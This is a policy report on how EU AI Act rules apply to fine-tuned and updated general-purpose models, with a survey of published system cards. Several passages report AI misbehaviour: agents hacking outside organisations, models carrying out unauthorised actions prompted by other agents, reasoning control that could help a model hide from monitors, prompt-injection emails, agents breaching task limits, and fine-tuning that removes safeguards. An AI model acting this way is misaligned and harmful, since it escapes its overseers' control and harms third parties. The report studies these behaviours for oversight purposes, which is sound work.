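The general FAQ describes a modifier's obligations as limited to documenting the modification, but the guidelines don't apply this limit to the duties on systemic risk. A modifier could argue that the limit does apply to them, because recital 109 limits "the obligations for providers" without distinguishing between them. Even if this argument succeeded, it would probably save little work, because the company has to test the whole modified model to find out whether fine-tuning has made it better at helping someone build a weapon.

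### How much training a third requires

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24. A second company then fine-tunes all the weights:

| Tokens used for fine-tuning | Compute | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.2 × 10^19 | 0.0007% |
| 10 billion | 4.2 × 10^21 | 0.07% |
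| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 | 6.7% |
| 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 33.3% |

One hundred million tokens is roughly the text of a thousand books, but the company would need 50,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. The European Commission wrote in its guidelines that few modifications might currently meet the criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". It repeats this in the FAQ on its AI Act service desk.

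At least one company has since far exceeded the one-third threshold. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. After users spotted references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that it had built on Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for roughly 25% of Composer 2's total compute. Cursor's own training would then have used three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of total compute at 85%, which would make its training 17 times the threshold.

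If those percentages refer to training compute as the guidelines define it, Cursor meets the indicative criterion for both models. It would then have to publish a summary of its training content if it offers them in the EU. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the method as further pre-training on a large dataset of code followed by reinforcement learning, and lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

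Cursor could argue that a coding model is too specialised to be general-purpose. The AI Office's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), gave a model trained only on code as an example that might not count as general-purpose for this reason. The final guidelines omit that example, and Composer's base model was trained on much more than code.

Cursor used Kimi through a platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. If control over the weights matters, the Commission might need to know what each company could do with them. The Commission doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Composer's status.

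Composer 2 might also have systemic risk. Its total training compute is about four times Kimi's, so it would exceed 10^25 operations if training Kimi took more than 2.5 × 10^24.

### Small changes with large effects

The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally. A larger model needs more compute to learn from the same data, so modifying one would exceed a fixed threshold more easily. But the original compute also depends on how much data the first developer used. A company that fine-tunes our 70-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens uses 6.7% of the original compute. If the first developer had trained the model on only 2 trillion tokens, the same fine-tuning would use 50%, and the company would be a provider.

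This makes some sense, since another trillion tokens may well change a lightly trained model more than a heavily trained one. But compute is a weaker guide to the size of the change when a model is fine-tuned on a small dataset. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025) cites research showing that even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. It adds that an attacker can do serious damage with a small amount of poisoned training data. A company could also fine-tune a chatbot on hate speech, or on examples that contradict its safety training, with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

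One reason the Commission gives for the threshold in its guidelines is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk should therefore consider in its risk assessment that someone may remove the safeguards with little compute. But a model without systemic risk needs no such assessment, and even when there is one, nobody has to document what a particular modifier did.

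The Commission could also rely on the legal test, since stripping the safeguards from a highly capable model arguably causes a significant change in systemic risk, however little compute it takes. But a company treated as a provider on this basis would have reason to complain, because under the FAQ only changes above the one-third threshold would count.

### Whether successive changes add up

The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and don't explain what happens when there are several. Suppose a company modifies the 70-billion-parameter model five times in a year, using 5 × 10^23 operations each time. Each modification uses 8% of the original compute, but all five together use 40%.

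The better reading is that one company's changes should be counted together. The legal test concerns how far the model has changed, and a company could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting one long training run into five short ones. But the text doesn't require counting them together, and a company that counted each round separately could defend its choice.

Adding up the compute used for successive changes is harder to justify when different companies make them. If company A modifies the model with 1.5 × 10^24 operations and company B modifies A's version with another 1.5 × 10^24, the two changes together use 48% of the original compute, but neither company has exceeded a third. B's share is 24% if "the original model" means the first developer's version, and 19% if it means A's. Holding B responsible for A's work would be unfair, but otherwise nobody has to document a heavily modified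 model. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* identifies fine-tuning along the value chain as one of several possible loopholes in the EU rules.

A similar gap exists around 10^25 operations, above which the act presumes systemic risk. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and a modifier adds 1.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The guidelines count the compute behind reused weights toward a model's cumulative total, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning compute likely counts too, which puts the modified model above the threshold. But the modifier used only a sixth of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the indicative one-third criterion, and the first developer's model was below the threshold. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

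### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

The AI Office's April 2025 consultation draft would have closed the gap around 10^25 and set much lower thresholds for most changes.

| | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for ordinary provider duties | About 3 × 10^21 operations | A third of the original model's compute |
| Threshold for systemic-risk duties, if the original model has systemic risk | About 3 × 10^24 operations | A third of the original model's compute |
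| Combined compute first exceeds 10^25 | Modifier takes on systemic-risk duties if it knows the original total or should know it | No separate rule |
| Developer's own changes | Can create a distinct model above the same thresholds | Never create a new model |

The draft set the threshold at a third of the compute at which a model would fall into each category, while the final guidelines use a third of the compute used to train the original model. Under the draft, a company fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model would have become a provider after about 8 billion tokens. Under the final guidelines, it can use up to 5 trillion without becoming one. The difference is also large for the biggest models. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, the final threshold is 10^26, the same amount of compute that California uses to define a frontier model.

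In response to the draft, Hacker and Holweg supported its rule on combined compute because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development among themselves. The guidelines don't explain why the Commission dropped the rule.

The last row of the table matters most for updates. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says that this threshold applies only to downstream companies, and that the original provider's later work on a model never creates a new model. If Moonshot had done Cursor's training itself, the EU would have regarded the result as another version of Kimi K2.5, even though the weights could have been identical. Moonshot would have had to keep its existing documentation up to date, but the one-third rule would not have applied.

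### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Because the threshold is a simple number, a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its own guidelines can work out with one division that the rule doesn't apply to it. Hacker and Holweg accept that a clear threshold makes the rules more predictable and easier to enforce. They also consider the opposite approach, which would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless tests showed that its risks hadn't materially changed. This would fit the act's focus on risk, but many smaller companies lack the staff or expertise to run such tests.

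Their proposal combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check for new or increased risks. A company would normally count as a provider if it exceeded the one-third threshold or if the scan found major risks. They think one third may be too high by itself but can be justified if a scan always accompanies it.

The scan could also cover changes that use no training compute. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a system that retrieves documents for a model to use in its answers. The company that built the system might become a provider if the documents come from a nuclear oversight agency, but wouldn't if they come from an ordinary company archive.

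It is hard to decide which risks are major. Hacker and Holweg discuss a system that gives factory workers maintenance advice from outdated manuals, which could get someone killed. They conclude that such a system generally shouldn't make the company a model provider, because liability law already deals with that kind of harm. The distinction is sensible, but a small company without a lawyer might not make it. Companies also have an interest in finding their own modifications harmless.

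*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers placing duties on the original developer instead. A regulator could, for example, require it to:

- prevent customers from fine-tuning with more than a certain amount of compute;
- block fine-tuning that would degrade the model's safeguards;
- refuse access to companies that have previously broken the rules when modifying a model.

Blocking harmful fine-tuning would address the changes that use too little compute to trigger the one-third rule. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own API is well placed to do this, but it can't once people have downloaded the weights. Developers of open-weight models would have to make the safeguards harder to remove or not release the weights.

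The Commission could make a smaller change without new legislation by keeping the one-third threshold for most modifications and listing a few that count whatever their size, such as deliberately removing safeguards from a model with systemic risk. The legal test already refers to significant changes in systemic risk, so the Commission would only need to explain when a small modification meets that test.

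## What the EU asks when a developer updates its own model

The one-third rule doesn't apply when a developer updates its own model, because the European Commission regards the result as the same model however much compute the update used. The developer therefore normally revises its existing documents for a point release instead of preparing new ones.

### One model from pre-training onwards

Under what the Commission calls the lifecycle approach, a model's lifecycle begins when the provider starts the large pre-training run. Everything the provider, or a contractor on its behalf, then does to the model belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release.

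A developer that wants to know whether it has made a new model must therefore ask whether it has done another large pre-training run. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) identifies that run as the central concept for changes by the original provider. The Commission describes it as the "foundational" run that builds general capabilities, but sets no minimum amount of compute or data. Some cases are easier than others:

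- **Training new weights from scratch on broad data:** This is another large pre-training run, so the result is a new model, even if the developer presents it as a point release.
- **Reinforcement learning or fine-tuning:** The model stays the same, whatever the scale.
- **More pre-training on existing weights:** The model probably stays the same, because the first run laid the foundation. The developer could spend more compute on the second run than on the first.
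- **Distillation into a smaller model:** This is unclear. The Commission mentions distillation as one way a provider may develop a "model", which suggests that the student can be a version of its teacher. But a student that starts from random weights and learns from trillions of tokens has arguably had a foundational run of its own.

The provider makes the initial decision about whether an update counts as a new model. Outsiders can rarely check that decision, because developers often don't disclose whether a point release has a new base model. The AI Office can request the training records and disagree with the provider.

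Some providers have a strong reason to call a release an update. If a model reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. If a developer released a model there in June 2025 and an update from the same pre-training run in December 2026, the update would not have to comply until 2 August 2027, while a newly pre-trained model released on the same day would have to comply immediately.

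An update can also change a model's legal status. Providers of models below 10^25 operations must keep tracking compute after release, and notify the Commission within two weeks of a model exceeding that threshold or of learning that it will. If a provider has persuaded the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, it must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. A much more capable version could well change them.

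### Keeping the technical documentation current

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to keep two sets of documentation up to date and to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's general FAQ describes what the documentation covers and who can see it. A separate Commission FAQ explains when to revise the summary.

| Document | Main contents | Who can see it | When the provider revises it |
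|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Architecture, training process, data, compute, energy use, test results | The AI Office, on request; national authorities can ask through the AI Office | Throughout the lifecycle, with no fixed interval |
| Documentation for downstream providers (Annex XII) | Intended tasks, acceptable use, inputs and outputs, integration requirements, training data | Companies that build the model into their own systems, without having to ask | Throughout the lifecycle, with no fixed interval |
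| Summary of training content | Content used for training | Everyone | At six-month intervals if further training has made it out of date, or sooner if the new data is significant enough |

A point release nearly always makes some of the technical documentation out of date. A round of reinforcement learning, for example, changes the compute total, the description of the training process and probably the test results. But the provider doesn't have to send the revised version to anyone, so the AI Office may not discover that the documentation is out of date until it asks for a copy.

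Customers can more easily notice that their own documentation is out of date, and the AI Act gives them a right to complain. In August 2026, the European Commission announced that the AI Office had opened a channel where companies that build on general-purpose models can report infringements.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept more specific rules. The Code's Transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), requires them to update their documentation for new versions of the same model and keep the earlier documentation. The AI Office can then compare the two to see how the model has changed. For models with systemic risk, signatories must also keep, for at least ten years after release, detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations, safeguards and integration into larger systems.

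### When a Model Report needs an update

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must complete a Model Report before placing such a model on the market, and must give the AI Office access to it by the time of placement.

The report explains why the signatory considers the model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. It also includes the system prompt, the test results and a description of each version in service. The signatory must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, so the AI Office should have some warning of major updates.

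A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions that the signatory listed in the report has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. Propensities are behavioural tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances include the tools and systems the model can reach.
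3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, or have materially improved test methods.

This trigger covers much more than a compute threshold does. A developer that gives its model a new tool for controlling computers may have to update the Model Report without training the model further. The last two examples don't require any change to the model. A "similar model" can belong to another company, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models could have given other developers grounds to update their own reports.

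The signatory must also update the report if several minor releases together undermine its existing justification, even if no single release would have done so. SB 53 doesn't settle whether developers must consider the combined effect of changes in this way.

The signatory still has to decide which changes are material. If it built a wide safety margin into its first assessment, it can argue that its justification still holds after a fairly large improvement. This is partly the Code's design, since the margin is meant to allow for later gains in capability. But a signatory that overestimated its margin could release several stronger versions before updating the report.

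The Code also requires signatories to run lighter tests at trigger points that they define in their frameworks, based for example on time, training compute or user access. These tests help a developer find out whether an update is material. But OpenAI and xAI write in their frameworks only that they "may" run such tests.

### Before or after release

If a deliberate change to a model requires an updated report, the signatory must finish both a full risk assessment and the report before it makes the change available. If the update is required for another reason, such as an incident, the signatory must finish both within a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of that reason.

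The AI Office may not receive the updated report until after the release, because the signatory has five business days from internal approval to provide it. The signatory can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim report. That report must contain the justification for accepting the risks and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape.

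The rule therefore makes the developer examine the change before release, but it doesn't give the AI Office time to review the results first, and the Code doesn't require the Office's approval.

### The six-monthly check

A signatory must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this update if at least one of three exceptions applies:

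- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the signatory last provided the report or an update.
- The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The first exception is narrow because it doesn't contain the word "materially", so even a modest change in how readily a model refuses requests might make it unavailable. The second exception depends on a forecast, and the Code doesn't specify what happens if the launch slips. The sensible reading is that the update becomes due once the signatory no longer expects to launch within a month.

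### The conditions for "similarly safe or safer"

To use this status, a signatory compares a model with a "safe reference model", one systemic risk at a time. The reference model must meet all three of these conditions:

1. It reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it completed the full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable, and the AI Office received its Model Report.
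2. The signatory has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The model under comparison must also meet three conditions:

1. After identifying the model's risks, the signatory doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different scenario for the risk in question.
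2. The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant lightweight benchmarks. These must be at least state of the art and cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be reasonably foreseen to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has materially increased.

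The signatory must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

If a model qualifies, the signatory doesn't need independent external evaluators to test it for that risk. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

A developer could try to use this status to avoid reporting a long series of small improvements, by comparing each version only with the one before. The first condition for a reference model makes this difficult. Suppose version 1 had a full assessment and version 2 qualified as similarly safe without one. Version 2 can't serve as the reference for version 3, so the developer must compare version 3 with version 1. The Code's glossary states that "model" means a single version when signatories compare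 models, which weakens the argument that version 1's assessment also covers version 2 because they are legally the same model.

### One point release with two different results

Suppose a signatory places its most capable model on the EU market on 4 May 2026 and gives the AI Office the Model Report that day. It plans a point release for 6 October, after further post-training of the same base model.

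In the first case, the training only shortens answers and fixes some formatting. The developer adds the new compute, data and test results to its technical documentation. The developer's lighter tests show no gain in capability, so it can release the new version without updating the Model Report.

The six-monthly update is due on 4 November. Shorter answers might count as a changed propensity, so the developer may not want to rely on the first exception. It can instead compare the October version with the May version, which has had a full assessment. If the October version meets the conditions for every identified risk, the developer does not have to send anything.

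The AI Office might then know very little about the October version, because a signatory explains its use of the "similarly safe or safer" status in the Model Report, and this developer hasn't updated its report. The AI Office would have to request the developer's records of the decision.

Now assume the same training makes the model much better at hacking. In the lighter tests in early September, it completes 45% of a set of simulated attacks, up from 20%. The developer should treat this as a material change and carry out a full assessment before the release. Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

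Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so tests that start on 7 September would end on 2 October. The developer also needs outside evaluators for the cyber risk, unless it has searched for qualified ones and failed to appoint any. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work on the other risks if that work is still appropriate.

If the developer finds the cyber risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. If it finds the risk acceptable and approves the updated report on 5 October, it can release the model the next day. It must send the report to the AI Office by 12 October, or by about 2 November if the 15-day extension is added to the usual five days. The next six-monthly update is then due in spring 2027.

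The updated report must include a changelog explaining how and why the developer revised it. SB 53 doesn't require a description of the change, but the report it requires is public. Under the Code, the developer must publish a summary of the update only as far as needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A large gain in hacking ability probably meets that test, though the developer again makes the first judgement.

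### Who has signed

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories may have no model with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

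xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore follows the Code's rules on Model Reports but must show in some other way that it keeps its Article 53 documentation current. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported, and was still missing from the list in September 2026. So were the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

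Developers that have not signed the Code have the same duties under the AI Act. The European Commission expects them to report their own measures to the AI Office and explain why these are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. Meta could present its criteria for new preparedness reports as part of such an explanation.

Companies that haven't signed the Code may also receive more requests for information, including about modifications throughout a model's lifecycle, so they could face more questions about point releases than signatories do. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine to reflect commitments they have carried out.

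The Code is voluntary, so failing to update a Model Report doesn't automatically break the law. To fine a signatory, the Commission would need to show a breach of the act, such as a failure to continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks. A missed update would be useful evidence of such a failure.

The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which aims to help them apply the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce's July 2026 meeting covered how to implement specific safety measures. The taskforce would be a good place to agree on what makes a change "material".

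### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission couldn't investigate providers, order corrective measures or impose fines, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand information, which could include the compute records and test results for an update;
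- request access to a model and evaluate it;
- require measures to reduce risk;
- ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine providers.

According to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, although the European Commission still prefers to begin with technical discussions. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their risk duties.

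In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine, a recall, or any action over a missing Model Report update.

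The AI Office also has limited capacity to check updates itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit. With several companies releasing new versions every few weeks, the AI Office will probably depend on developers' own reports, customer complaints and whistleblower tips.

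The AI Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, and it doesn't appear to have changed the rules on updates. It centralises enforcement for general-purpose AI in the AI Office, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. That affects who supervises products built on these models more than it affects Model Reports, which signatories were already sending to the AI Office.

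## What developers publish voluntarily for point releases

The Model Reports that companies send to the AI Office are confidential, and SB 53 requires a public report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For many updates, the public can therefore read about safety tests only if the developer publishes them voluntarily.

The table covers 15 announced updates from 2025 and 2026. All but one come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the table can't support conclusions about current practice at Google, xAI or Meta.

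| Update | Document | Document date | Tests and carried-over results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Model card | 16 April 2025, three weeks after release | Brief account of safety tests |
| GPT-4.1 | No system card | None | Some results on a web page a month later |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Addendum | 5 August 2025 (release day) | Safety and capability tests rerun; relies on the Claude 4 card for the rest |
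| GPT-5-Codex | Addendum | 15 September 2025 (release day) | Tests for a coding agent; relies on the GPT-5 card for the rest |
| GPT-5.1 | Addendum | 12 November 2025 (release day) | Basic safety tests rerun, mental health tests added; GPT-5's safety approach carried over |
| GPT-5.2 | Update to the GPT-5 card | 11 December 2025 (release day) | Safety tests rerun; earlier safety approach carried over |
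| GPT-5.4 Pro | No card of its own | None | The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Full card | 1 September 2026 | Seven areas tested; Fable 5's biological safeguards carried over |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card | 22 September 2026 | Most tests run, some skipped for Luna; GPT-5.6 safeguards carried over |
| Dots | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card | 29 September 2026 (release day) | Behaviour tested in the new product; capability ratings carried over |
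| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October update | Separate update document | 7 October 2026 | Safety, jailbreaks, health and alignment |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card | 26 October 2026 | Much the same areas, plus the safety of actions taken with tools |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Addendum | 30 October 2026 | Usefulness in life sciences, dangerous capabilities, safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Full card | No later than 11 November 2026, two days after release | Main areas tested; alignment risk assessed as a change from before |
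| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Full card | 17 November 2026 (release day) | Dangerous capabilities and alignment tested, with some new biology tests |

Nine of the updates have a document that builds on an earlier card, four have a card of their own, and two have neither.

### Missing and late cards in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch this was because it was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called system cards the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said GPT-4.1 didn't introduce new ways of interacting with the model or surpass the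 company's o3 model in intelligence.

This is a fair reason to skip some tests of dangerous capabilities, since OpenAI had already tested a stronger model, but not to skip tests of behaviour, because a less capable model can still behave worse. Within days of the release, the AI researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o did after the same fine-tuning.

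Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It said the release was experimental and that it planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. Critics pointed out that the public could already use the model, and that Google had promised the US government in 2023 to report on significant new models. When the card came out on 16 April, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the documentation "meager".

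Today, a developer could not excuse a missing report on a model above SB 53's compute threshold by calling the release a preview or denying that the model was at the frontier.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, its policy required a comprehensive assessment only for a "notably more capable" model, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 didn't meet that standard. It ran automated tests anyway and published the results in an addendum on the day of release, along with the reason for the lighter testing.

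### Different labels, similar contents

The title of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) gives little indication of its contents. The document describes a change to two models that kept their names, and it has sections on harmful requests, protections for users under 18, images, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), health, hallucinations and alignment.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a model with a new name, but has nearly the same sections. It adds one on "agentic safe completions", which measure whether a model acts safely when it uses tools. The October update for Sol and Luna has no such section, so a company that uses those models as agents can learn less from it.

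OpenAI published a document for the October update, which is unusual because customers would have seen no new model name. It published no system card for GPT-4.1, even though that model had a new name.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is much more specialised. It covers a model for life-sciences research and first assesses how useful the model is for medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research. It then describes the biological tests that OpenAI uses to look for dangerous capabilities, including four for its highest risk level, Critical. These tests make sense for a variant that OpenAI built to be better at biology, where results for the original model would be least reliable.

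### Inside the appendix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models related to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained them with "similar methods". They have no system card of their own, but the appendix about them in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) serves as an addendum.

| Part of the assessment | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
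| Alignment tests | Run | Run |
| Simulation of coding work inside OpenAI | Run | No result |
| Ability to control its written reasoning | Run | Omitted |
| Ability to evade monitors | Run | No result |
| Biology tests for the High risk level | Run | Run |
| Biology tests for the Critical risk level | Run | Skipped |
| Cybersecurity tests | Run | Run |
| Safeguards for biology and cybersecurity | Carried over from GPT-5.6 Sol | Carried over from GPT-5.6 Luna |

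The new alignment tests show why OpenAI couldn't have just reused Astra's results for Sol. In one test, the models came across a message board where other agents had apparently left instructions to do something improper. Of the runs in which a model found the board, Astra tried to communicate in 27% and Sol in 26%. Astra never carried out the unauthorised action, but Sol did in 11% of those runs, compared with 52% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

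On another test, judging Sol by Astra's results would have made Sol look worse than it was. OpenAI told the models how to format their private reasoning, for example by alternating capital and lowercase letters. A model that can control its reasoning may be better able to hide something from a monitor that reads that reasoning. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 23.2%.

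OpenAI skipped the Critical-level biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test. This is a sensible way to save effort, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below all four Critical thresholds. However, a model that scores lower on one set of tests may score higher on another. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.534 on a Critical-level test about packaging genes into viral shells, slightly above the more capable Astra's 0.528. Both were below the 0.600 threshold, so the difference didn't affect OpenAI's conclusion.

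Someone who read only the appendix would miss several things:

- **The safeguards.** OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for these, so they need a third document, about an older generation of models.
- **How the tests work.** For most tests, the appendix gives results and points to the main card for a full description.
- **Limits on the alignment results.** Sol and Luna never tried to cheat by exploiting a weakness that OpenAI had planted in a hacking test. In the main card's change log, OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.
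- **What the comparison scores refer to.** The main card warns that scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. A result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" may therefore describe a different version from the one in the GPT-5.6 card.

The last item also means that readers can't reliably trace a model's progress by lining up one card after another. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards anyway, because it changes its tests, graders and datasets. For the appendix, it updated five of the alignment tests and gave Astra new scores on them. It also stopped using two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal differences. (A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that a model reads.)

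The main card's change log makes later corrections easier to find. It lists six changes in September, including corrected health scores for Astra after OpenAI found a misconfigured test. It doesn't list the September fix to how Sol and Luna encoded images, so someone who relied on the system card would not have known to rerun tests that used images.

### A new product with the same model

On 29 September, OpenAI added another appendix to the Astra card, covering a product called dots. Dots are agents that run continuously, each with its own cloud computer and browser, and can follow up on tasks across email, text messages and Slack. Because they use the existing GPT-6 Astra model, a documentation requirement triggered by training compute would never apply to them. OpenAI still tested the product and published the results on the day it launched.

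The tests focused on risks that arise when an agent works unsupervised for long periods. In one, OpenAI sent dots 500 simulated emails per run, a third of them written to trick the agent into actions such as revealing private information or diverting payments. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded over 100 runs.

Another test gave dots a series of tasks with different limits on what they were allowed to do. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. A violation could be as minor as carrying information from one task into another, and none was severe. Tests of Astra on single tasks could not have revealed this pattern.

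OpenAI carried over Astra's capability ratings, which were Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Reusing the cybersecurity rating matters little, since Critical is the top level. Reusing the biology rating is more debatable, since it could still rise. An agent with its own computer and much more time might make more progress on a difficult biological task than the same model does in an ordinary test. The appendix contains no biology tests run with dots.

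The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, published earlier in the year, didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, whereas OpenAI included the Pro version of GPT-5.5 in that model's main card. A Pro version's extra computation can improve results on the tests that determine a risk rating, so the omission matters even though OpenAI could argue that it had already assessed the underlying model.

### One Claude model with two sets of safeguards

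Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

Anthropic tests Mythos to measure what the model can do, and Fable to show what most users will experience. It identifies the version in each section. The version matters because Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests and much of its alignment assessment on Mythos, which most customers can't use. A classifier may block a Fable user's request for help with a cyberattack even if the underlying model would have answered.

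The joint card also makes it easier to see what Anthropic carried over. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and Anthropic still places the model below its threshold for replacing rare experts in developing new weapons. The cybersecurity safeguards changed to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. This helps defenders, who need to find flaws before they can fix them, but it also helps everyone else find them.

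This card runs to more than 200 pages, but a reader who wants the whole argument also needs Anthropic's latest Risk Report, published in August. In the card, Anthropic describes how Mythos 5.1 changes that report's analysis. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to incidents that it discusses in the Risk Report.

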